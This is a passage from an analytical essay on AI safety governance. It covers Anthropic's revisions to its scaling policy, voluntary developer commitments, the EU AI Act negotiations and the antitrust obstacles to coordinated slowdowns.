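Timing alone is poor evidence of a bargain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, on the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to relax limits on military use of its models. The article reports no link between the two events, which concerned different rules. A company trying to satisfy the Pentagon would have changed its usage policy, as Hegseth had asked.

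### How exceptions become normal

A safety rule can fail without a bargain or a deliberate breach, as one did at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that hot gas had badly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead.

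Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's last flight. On 28 January 1986, an unusually cold morning, hot gas escaped through another booster joint soon after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

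In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers first saw O-ring damage years before the accident, analysed it and concluded that the joint would still hold. After the shuttle flew again and came back safely, they compared new damage with what they had already accepted, so somewhat worse damage seemed tolerable.

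Vaughan called this shift in the standard the normalization of deviance. Each decision followed the agency's procedures and came with a technical justification, so the people involved thought they were obeying the rules. Pressure to keep flying influenced which arguments seemed reasonable. Because the information was spread across several organisations and levels of management, few people could see how far the standard had moved.

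Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In one area, it had not explicitly designed its tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to ensure that they gave warning well before a model became dangerous. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

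Both changes had sensible reasons. Rushed tests can be worse than late ones, and Anthropic could not yet estimate the margin reliably. Good administrative practice also recommends revising a rule that repeatedly produces exceptions. But NASA's engineers had sensible reasons too, and a series of such revisions can take a company far from its original standard. Anthropic revised its October 2024 definition of the threshold for automated research in March 2025 and again in February, April and July 2026, while its models were getting closer to the threshold.

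Two differences count in Anthropic's favour. It published each revision, whereas Mulloy's waivers never reached the officials who approved the launch. It also eventually declared that it had met the threshold, while a company wholly subject to the process Vaughan describes would have kept explaining the evidence away. But NASA's engineers had the advantage of being able to take the boosters apart after each flight and measure the damage, whereas an AI company that skips a test may never learn what the test would have found.

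## Joint commitments among developers

Companies usually justify competitor clauses by citing the fear that rivals will not accept the same duty. A joint commitment ought to reduce that fear, because the rivals accept the duty together. Developers have signed several since 2023, but most of these commitments let each company decide what it has promised.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

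In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities before major releases, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models could do.

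The scope clause exempted every model then on the market. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean the next generation of models. But "current" is ambiguous. If the frontier moves with each new release, a company whose models always trail it could keep releasing them without ever having to test one.

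Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. For companies well behind GPT-4, this was stricter than the July wording, under which they would have promised very little.

Other changes loosened the text. Companies now had to consider dangers such as weapons development only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The passages on testing and information sharing also became subject to "contractual obligations", so a developer could perhaps cite a confidentiality agreement to withhold a finding. There is no evidence that anyone traded the looser wording for the wider scope.

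Both sets of commitments were meant to last only until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Those regulations did not have to be as strict, so a weaker law could end the commitments. The White House offered no relief in return, and described the July commitments as a first step towards binding rules.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included all seven July 2023 signatories, newer rivals such as xAI and France's Mistral, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. The list later grew to 20 companies, including Nvidia, according to Longterm Wiki.

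The Seoul text contains a much stronger promise than the White House ones. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. Its approach "may evolve in the future", provided the company publishes the change and the reasons for it. It may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

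The Seoul commitments have no competitor clause, so a company's duty to hold back a dangerous model does not depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all later added some version of such a clause to their own policies.

Self-set thresholds also do little to reassure rivals. A developer that sees a rival sign learns that the rival will stop somewhere, but not where, so it has little more reason to hold back than before. The text did require every signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Whether companies kept their other promises is disputed. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern that Google DeepMind was not keeping its promises.

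### The Frontier Model Forum

The July 2023 commitments also required companies to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, began that month. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the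 scope "deliberately narrow". Sharing is voluntary, and neither document mentions a common safety threshold or a duty to delay a release.

Members contribute their findings to a shared pool, partly to receive the others' findings in exchange, but no member excuses another from a duty. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives outsiders few details to check.

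The Forum does want some protection from governments. It warns that if sharing information with other members can trigger a duty to report an incident to a regulator, companies will "rationally limit what they share". That is probably true, and sharing is useful because rivals can act quickly on a warning about a new jailbreak. But if the protection were too broad, six companies could know about a serious danger without any government knowing.

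### The EU Code and its menu of duties

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Under the safety chapter, signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable, but they must justify their criteria.

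The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the benefits of signing the Code of Practice. For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign must prove compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission also said that if signatories did not implement everything immediately, it would not necessarily treat them as having broken the Code, but would assume good faith and help them comply. The Commission gave up little by being lenient at first, because it could not enforce these duties until August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

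About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A September 2026 version of the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026.

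xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It regarded the rules on transparency and copyright as harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must now show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on both.

xAI would probably have stayed out if the Code had been all or nothing, so offering the chapters separately seems to have won its signature on the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk. This doesn't seem to have led other companies to sign fewer chapters, since xAI was still the only partial signatory on the September 2026 list. One reason may be that a company that skips a chapter loses the easier way of proving compliance with that part of the law. That discourages casual opt-outs, much as a fee discourages casual use of an escape clause.

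Letting companies sign individual chapters does not always persuade them to join. Meta could have signed one chapter, as xAI did, but signed none. Two companies are also a small sample, and nobody knows whether xAI would have signed every chapter if that had been the only way to join.

Letting companies choose which commitments to accept is also safer in the EU than it would be elsewhere. Meta and xAI remain bound by the AI Act, so their choices mainly affect how they prove compliance. In a purely voluntary agreement like Seoul's, a company that declined the duty to hold back dangerous models would have no such duty.

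Of these texts, only the Code involves a documented exchange. The Commission offers signatories lighter scrutiny in return for following detailed practices it could not otherwise require. But it makes the same offer to every developer, and no company accepted a rival's exemption in return for its own. The White House and Seoul texts record only a common minimum, much of which each company defines for itself.

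### An exemption from competition law

None of these agreements requires developers to slow down together, and competition law is one reason such an agreement is hard to write. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they normally treat agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without this weighing.

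In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applied these rules to four schemes for pausing development after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed the schemes in 2023.

| How the pause works | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
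| Developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the developers' case |
| A law requires the pause | None |

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare restriction on output. It suggests that rivals would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. Felstead questions a long-standing promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI. If OpenAI carried out this promise by agreement with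 a rival, that agreement might be illegal.

Developers may need an exemption from antitrust law before they can accept a joint safety commitment. Felstead considers several ways to provide one, including an amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it does not protect most restrictions on output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

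Another proposal, a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, copies a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The bill would exempt the exchange of information or assistance aimed at reducing risks from frontier models. This would make it safer for a developer to warn a rival about a dangerous capability, but it's less clear that the exemption would cover a promise to stop training.

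Agencies could also issue guidance, which is quicker than legislation. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had presumed some projects lawful, such as collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. That threshold would not help an agreement among most of the leading developers, so new guidance would need a rule made for AI safety. Guidance also can't stop private lawsuits, and a new administration can withdraw it.

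On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate limits on AI development, which might cover computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this would need government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the companies had coordinated a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The suit shows that developers who coordinate risk private litigation, though not that these companies broke the law.

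Officials were mostly unsympathetic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety cooperation needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

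The companies' own conduct gives the sceptics some support. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said days after Amodei's essay that no developer had asked for a meeting. By then, OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without an exemption. By early October, however, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

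In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it would respond to a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another argued that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against greater safety. At least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber chose the contributors, so their answers can't be assumed to represent the profession.

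Much of this disagreement comes from treating different kinds of cooperation as one. Even Felstead, who favours reform, thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident sharing, so the sceptics have a strong case about the work developers already do together. They are less convincing about a binding agreement to slow training, where the law is strictest and a review letter would not stop a subscriber from suing.

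A legal duty to slow down would avoid the problem without an exemption, and it would also bind developers that refused to cooperate. Amodei made the second point in the September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, where he called regulation of all US frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI. The waiver is mainly a substitute for a law that Congress has not passed. Granting the waiver in return for a binding slowdown would be an exception trade, but so far the companies have only asked for the waiver.

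Any exemption would also need to distinguish agreements to do more for safety from agreements to do less. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to cut emissions, then agreed not to clean exhaust gases beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers with a broad exemption could similarly agree not to exceed a common minimum safety standard.

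## The negotiating record of the EU AI Act

Governments and lawmakers settled the AI Act duties that underlie the Code of Practice in two rounds of bargaining, which ended in December 2023 and May 2026. They met in private but left more written records than company boards do, including a restricted note in which one side listed what it might offer.

### How a trilogue produces packages

An EU law needs the consent of both the European Parliament, which decides by majority, and the Council, where national governments vote. Council approval requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, so four governments that represent more than 35% of the population can block a law. The Commission writes the first draft and takes part in the talks.

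The Parliament and the Council each adopt their own version of a law, and small teams then merge the two in a trilogue. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the others, within limits that their ambassadors set. If the Parliament won't compromise, the presidency goes back to the ambassadors and asks them to widen those limits.

Spain, which held the presidency in late 2023, made such a request on 17 October in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). By then the teams had agreed on many of the less controversial provisions but failed to agree on three harder topics. They still had to negotiate foundation models (large models on which developers can build many different products), banned practices, policing and national security. The presidency wanted to explore "landing zones", or areas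 of likely agreement, on these at the next session and to have compromise texts ready for another on 6 December.

Leaving the hardest issues to the end makes package deals likely, because negotiators must settle them all at once while each side still wants something from the other. The Parliament and the Council then vote on the whole text. When the 2026 amendments reached that stage, officials advised the ambassadors that the Parliament's vote reflected the agreed compromise and should therefore be acceptable, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). By then, a government that disliked one exemption could oppose it only by voting against the whole text.

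Much of what happens in a trilogue is ordinary compromise. In 2023 the governments wanted to let companies test high-risk systems on the public outside supervised schemes. The Council of the EU note proposed to keep this permission but require approval from a national authority, halve the standard test period to six months and let people have their data deleted. The presidency wrote that it considered the extra safeguards necessary to reach agreement with the Parliament. The file contains no clearer record of one side conceding something to get the other's consent, but this isn't an exception trade because both concessions concern the same matter.

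### What each side wanted in 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses and had no separate rules for foundation models. It banned police from using live facial recognition or similar methods to identify people in public places, with exceptions, and it excluded systems made exclusively for military purposes.

In December 2022 the governments unanimously adopted a version with broader police exceptions and a new exemption for national security. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a stricter version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It would have banned live identification without exceptions. It would also have banned several other practices, including emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, and put duties on the developer of every foundation model.

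The main exemptions in dispute that autumn therefore had different backers. Governments in general wanted exemptions for their police and security services, but only France, Germany and Italy came to push for relief for foundation models.

### The policing package

The presidency openly proposed "a package" on policing. The Parliament would give up or narrow most of its additional bans, and the practices left unbanned would count as high-risk. In return, the governments might accept more safeguards and some monitoring at EU level. The Council of the EU note also suggested keeping all but two of the governments' exceptions for law enforcement.

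| Subject | Parliament's position | Presidency's proposal, October 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Complete ban | Ban with exceptions, including suspects in 16 types of serious crime | Ban with exceptions, including suspects in 16 types of serious crime |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Narrow ban in all four, or only in work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
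| Police systems in the EU's register | Public entry | Limited public entry, or a non-public section | Non-public section |
| Forecasts of migration | High-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| National security | Exemption for military systems only | Softer wording, closer to the EU treaties | Exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

The final Act follows the October proposals closely on most of these points. The Commission had proposed allowing live searches for suspects in any of 32 types of crime. The presidency listed 16, and the Act kept 14 of those, replacing arson and racist crime with hijacking and environmental crime.

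The Parliament also obtained several of the proposed safeguards. Police must notify national authorities each time they use live identification, and governments must send the Commission any national law that permits it within 30 days. The presidency had suggested a rule that only a judge could authorise a search, but the Act also accepts authorisation from an independent administrative authority. In an emergency, police can start a search without authorisation and request it within 24 hours.

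The border rules contain the clearest example of an exchange. The Parliament wanted to add two uses to the high-risk list: systems that detect or identify people at borders, and systems that forecast migration. The presidency suggested accepting the first and rejecting the second, and called this "a balanced compromise". The Act lists the first, with an exclusion for checking travel documents that the presidency had also proposed, and omits the second.

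The record documents the offer and a matching outcome, but not the Parliament's reasons for accepting. The presidency also defended its choice on the merits, since it thought forecasts had a negligible effect on anyone's rights, and the Parliament's negotiators may have agreed. The same caution applies to the larger policing package, although it is the best-documented trade involving exceptions in the Act's history.

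The national security exemption is a less clear example of a trade. The governments got more than their own presidency had suggested. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state agency or a private contractor operates them. A firm that sells a surveillance tool only to an intelligence service has no duties under the Act for that tool, but the Act applies if the police use it to investigate ordinary crime. The governments could argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and they could have won the exemption on that argument without conceding anything in return.

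### Foundation models and the demand for self-regulation

The October note proposed three layers of duties for foundation models. Every developer would document and test its models. Developers of "very capable" models, which the presidency would identify mainly by the computing power used in training, would also assess systemic risks, submit to independent audits and let EU-vetted testers attack their models to find weaknesses. Some of these duties would also apply to any general-purpose system with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million individual users.

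After France, Germany and Italy made known their opposition to binding rules of this kind, the Parliament's officials walked out of a preparatory meeting on 10 November. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and no sanctions would apply at first. The governments argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules.

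The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to form a blocking minority. A small concession to any fourth government might have been enough to give them a veto.

The Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, rather than the self-regulation some had sought. Developers of models that pose systemic risk have stricter duties. They must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But negotiators dropped the requirement to use EU-vetted testers and the separate tier for widely used systems. The figure of 10,000 business users remains only as a factor the Commission can consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

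The three governments may have consented in exchange for these cuts, but that is an inference from timing and interests. The Act's codes of practice were probably not a concession to the three, although they had asked for codes, because the Council of the EU note had already proposed a voluntary code for the most capable models a month before the joint paper appeared.

The Parliament's June version exempted open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption. The October note contained no exemption for open models either, but the final Act has one. A developer that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its parameters and technical details does not have to prepare the documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training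 data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

This suited France, since Mistral had released its first open-weight model that September. It also has a respectable justification, because anyone can inspect a published model directly, and an academic group that gives its work away may have no staff to write compliance documents. Without a statement from someone who took part in the negotiations, the French interest shows that France benefited but not that this was the motive.

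The Parliament may have given way on policing in return for binding rules on models. This would be the biggest trade of the negotiations, and it would link the two halves of the October note. The order of events is consistent with it. In the final session, which began on 6 December, negotiators settled the model rules on 7 December and then argued about policing until late on 8 December. Once the model rules were provisionally agreed, the Parliament had more to lose if the talks collapsed.

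But the presidency's written package covered only banned practices, policing and national security. The presidency put foundation models in a separate part of the same annex and proposed no exchange between the two parts. France also wanted relief on both policing and foundation models, so trading one for the other would have given it only half of what it wanted. A link between policing and models can at best be inferred, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the exchanges within policing.

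The ambassadors approved the result unanimously in February 2024, despite the earlier revolt, and the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46. The governments gave their final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

### The fight over industrial AI

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and border control, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. By late 2025 it was clear that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply would be delayed. In November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the AI omnibus, mainly to postpone the duties.

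The delay itself was not controversial. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* records that in March 2026 two parliamentary committees proposed fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The final law has the same dates.

The difficulty was how to regulate AI in products. An annex to the Act sorts product laws into two sections, A and B. AI in Section A products, which included machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, had to meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, legislators must write similar requirements into each product's own law. The Parliament's mandate deleted Section A and moved its contents to Section B, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

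Many governments opposed this. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* names Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among them. Those seven have only about 22% of the EU's population, too little to block the change by themselves, so the larger undecided countries mattered a great deal.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised German chief executives in April that he would push to exempt industrial AI from "the current regulatory straightjacket", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Caroli reports that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, bypassing the Social Democrats in his coalition. On 28 April the negotiators met for 12 hours and failed to agree. Industrial AI was the main obstacle, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026).

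Two days later, at a meeting of ministers in Cyprus, the German state secretary Markus Richter suggested a narrower solution. He recommended moving "industrial regulation" and leaving the rest in Section A, according to Agence Europe. France and Italy came to support Germany's position before the next session, by Caroli's account, and the Commission softened its opposition.

The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Of the twelve product laws in Section A, only the one on machinery was moved, which was close to what Richter had proposed a week earlier. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's lead negotiator on the internal market, denied that the exemption was a concession to Germany alone. In Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Kokalari said that many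 European companies had complained about the machinery rules. Even if they had, German pressure was no less important, since the German government chose the sector and the timing. According to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026), Germany had hoped for more.

The machinery exemption looks like a compromise between exempting twelve sectors and exempting none. Kokalari said that the Parliament had asked for twelve and the governments had accepted one. The Parliament also won a power for the Commission to reduce overlapping duties in the remaining sectors. No participant has identified a concession Germany made on another matter in return.

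The deadline probably helped the parties on the Parliament's right. If the talks had failed again, the first high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026, before most companies were ready. This would have hurt employers, banks and public authorities more than machine builders, whose duties were not due until August 2027. The machine builders' allies could therefore hold out a little longer than governments that wanted the delay for everyone else.

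The amendments then passed through each formal stage:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May | The governments' ambassadors approve the deal |
| 16 June | The Parliament adopts it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it |
| 24 July | It appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July | It enters into force |

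As the negotiators announced, the published law deletes machinery from Section A, leaves the other eleven product laws there and contains the two new starting dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the text Parliament adopted corresponds to the final act.

### Whether the left traded the exemption for the nudifier ban

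The nudifier ban, which also covers sexual material involving children, took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the European Union's final text, it is not limited to apps built for the purpose. A provider also breaks the law if its general system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary chatbot or image generator therefore needs working protections before it can go on sale.

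Governments added a policing exemption even to this ban at the last minute, so that officers could generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate criminal networks, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026). The final text leaves room for this where national law permits it.

According to Caroli, the Parliament's left prioritized the ban and relied on others to stop the industrial exemptions. Caroli is well placed to know, having advised a Socialist who was one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the original Act. But no participant quoted in the official statements describes the deal this way.

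The closest thing to official support comes from Michael McNamara, a member of the liberal Renew group who led the negotiations for the civil liberties committee. In March, according to the European Parliament's account of the committee vote, he welcomed a compromise that the centrist parties could accept and noted that it included the ban. The vote was 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, so most of the left must have supported a mandate that also moved all twelve product laws.

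McNamara had misgivings about the industrial exemption and warned, according to The Next Web, that shifting AI rules into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". This is good evidence that people who favoured the ban accepted an exemption they did not like. It was a trade only if the right also accepted the ban reluctantly, and the evidence for that is poor.

The EPP's negotiators defended the ban on nudification apps as their own. Kokalari told Euronews (2026) that Europe was "not accepting" of the apps. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), a colleague, Axel Voss, called the ban an important step, although the group gave its highest priority to more time and less red tape. The scandal over sexual images from Grok, xAI's chatbot, had made the ban popular across parties, and it would have been difficult for anyone to oppose, though politicians do sometimes praise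 terms they resisted in private.

The Parliament cannot have extracted the ban from the governments as a concession either. Member states' comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that Spain, with Slovenia's support, was already pressing for it inside the Council in February. The governments put the ban in their own mandate on 13 March, before the Parliament had adopted one. Both sides supported it by the session of 28 April, but the talks still collapsed.

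Participants' statements after the deal are less useful, because each group had a success to advertise. In a statement for Renew, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to "nudifiers"*, Rolland-Calligaro (2026) presents the package as raising the level of protection. The Greens told The Brussels Times that they had blocked further industrial exemptions and protected the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Both groups claimed gains on safety, and neither mentioned making concessions to get them.

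Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the final vote in June, support fell by 146 votes. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the right-wing Patriots group refused to back the final compromise and that French Socialists voted against it. If the left had struck a bargain in March, some of its members did not feel bound by it. Yet the June text exempted far fewer products than the March one, so the Socialists' objections probably went beyond machinery.

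Caroli's account plausibly describes how the left chose its priorities. A group with limited influence can decide to focus on one issue without any promise from its opponents. The claim that left and right traded concessions is still an inference, and there is good evidence for only one of the two concessions.

### Whether machinery deserved its exemption

The industry's main complaint was that two laws covered the same machine. In a statement carried by Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machine builders' association argued that existing law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. The complaint has some merit, because the EU's 2023 machinery law requires an outside assessment for certain safety components that learn from data and change their own behaviour. A small manufacturer that must satisfy a second law may pay for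 similar paperwork twice.

However, the European Union's own explanation for the amendments undercuts the argument. It describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because the Act deals with problems peculiar to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. A few paragraphs later, it justifies the machinery exemption by citing overlaps that "might" arise and the sector's "specific nature", but never explains how machinery differs from lifts or toys.

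Legislators also tolerated duplication more readily when they liked the rule. Slovenia had warned that the nudifier ban could repeat existing EU law, and Caroli notes that several other laws already covered some of what it prohibits. The negotiators still adopted it, which was reasonable if the older laws had failed to stop Grok. Overlap is a drawback to weigh against the extra protection, so it doesn't by itself justify an exemption.

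Missing standards are a better argument, but they support a delay rather than an exemption. A company can't reasonably build a product to an unfinished specification. But every product sector has received an extra year for that reason, and only machinery also got an exemption. Moving machinery to its own law may even create more work for the standards bodies, which must eventually prepare AI standards under that law too. Until they do, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

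Consumer and rights groups had objected to the amendments more broadly. More than 40 organisations wrote to the Parliament in April, especially concerned about biometric identification, AI in schools and medical AI. After the agreement, the European consumer organisation BEUC said the deal removed critical systems from the rules and created dangerous loopholes, according to Bracy. BEUC also feared that the Commission would use its new powers to weaken other safeguards later. But it welcomed the return of a requirement for companies to register systems they have judged not to be high-risk, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

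The critics overstate their case on machinery. The matching requirements in the machinery law must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accident reports. The exemption also does not change the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, so a factory system that rates workers' performance should still be covered. However, the new requirements will concern health and safety, whereas the Act also protects fundamental rights, so some protection could be lost.

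A more serious worry is that other industries will want the same treatment. Bracy reports that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a missed opportunity for makers of medical devices, most of them small firms that will still face two sets of rules. The legislators gave no reason that applies only to machinery, so they will find it hard to explain a refusal. Those industries can ask for the same treatment without new legislation, because the Commission has the power to limit overlapping duties and must decide which ones by August 2027.

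The requirements for machinery are due a year after that. According to the Greens, the Commission was very unhappy with the deadlines it was given. If the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline, AI in toys and lifts will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, while AI in industrial machines will only have to meet the general machinery rules.

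## Agreements between the US government and developers

The Trump administration bargained privately with AI companies in 2026 and has kept the most important result secret. Parts of it are public only because unnamed people described them to reporters. The EU institutions also bargained in private, but they had to publish the result.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about the model. The White House then drafted an executive order that would let developers show the government their most capable models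 before release.

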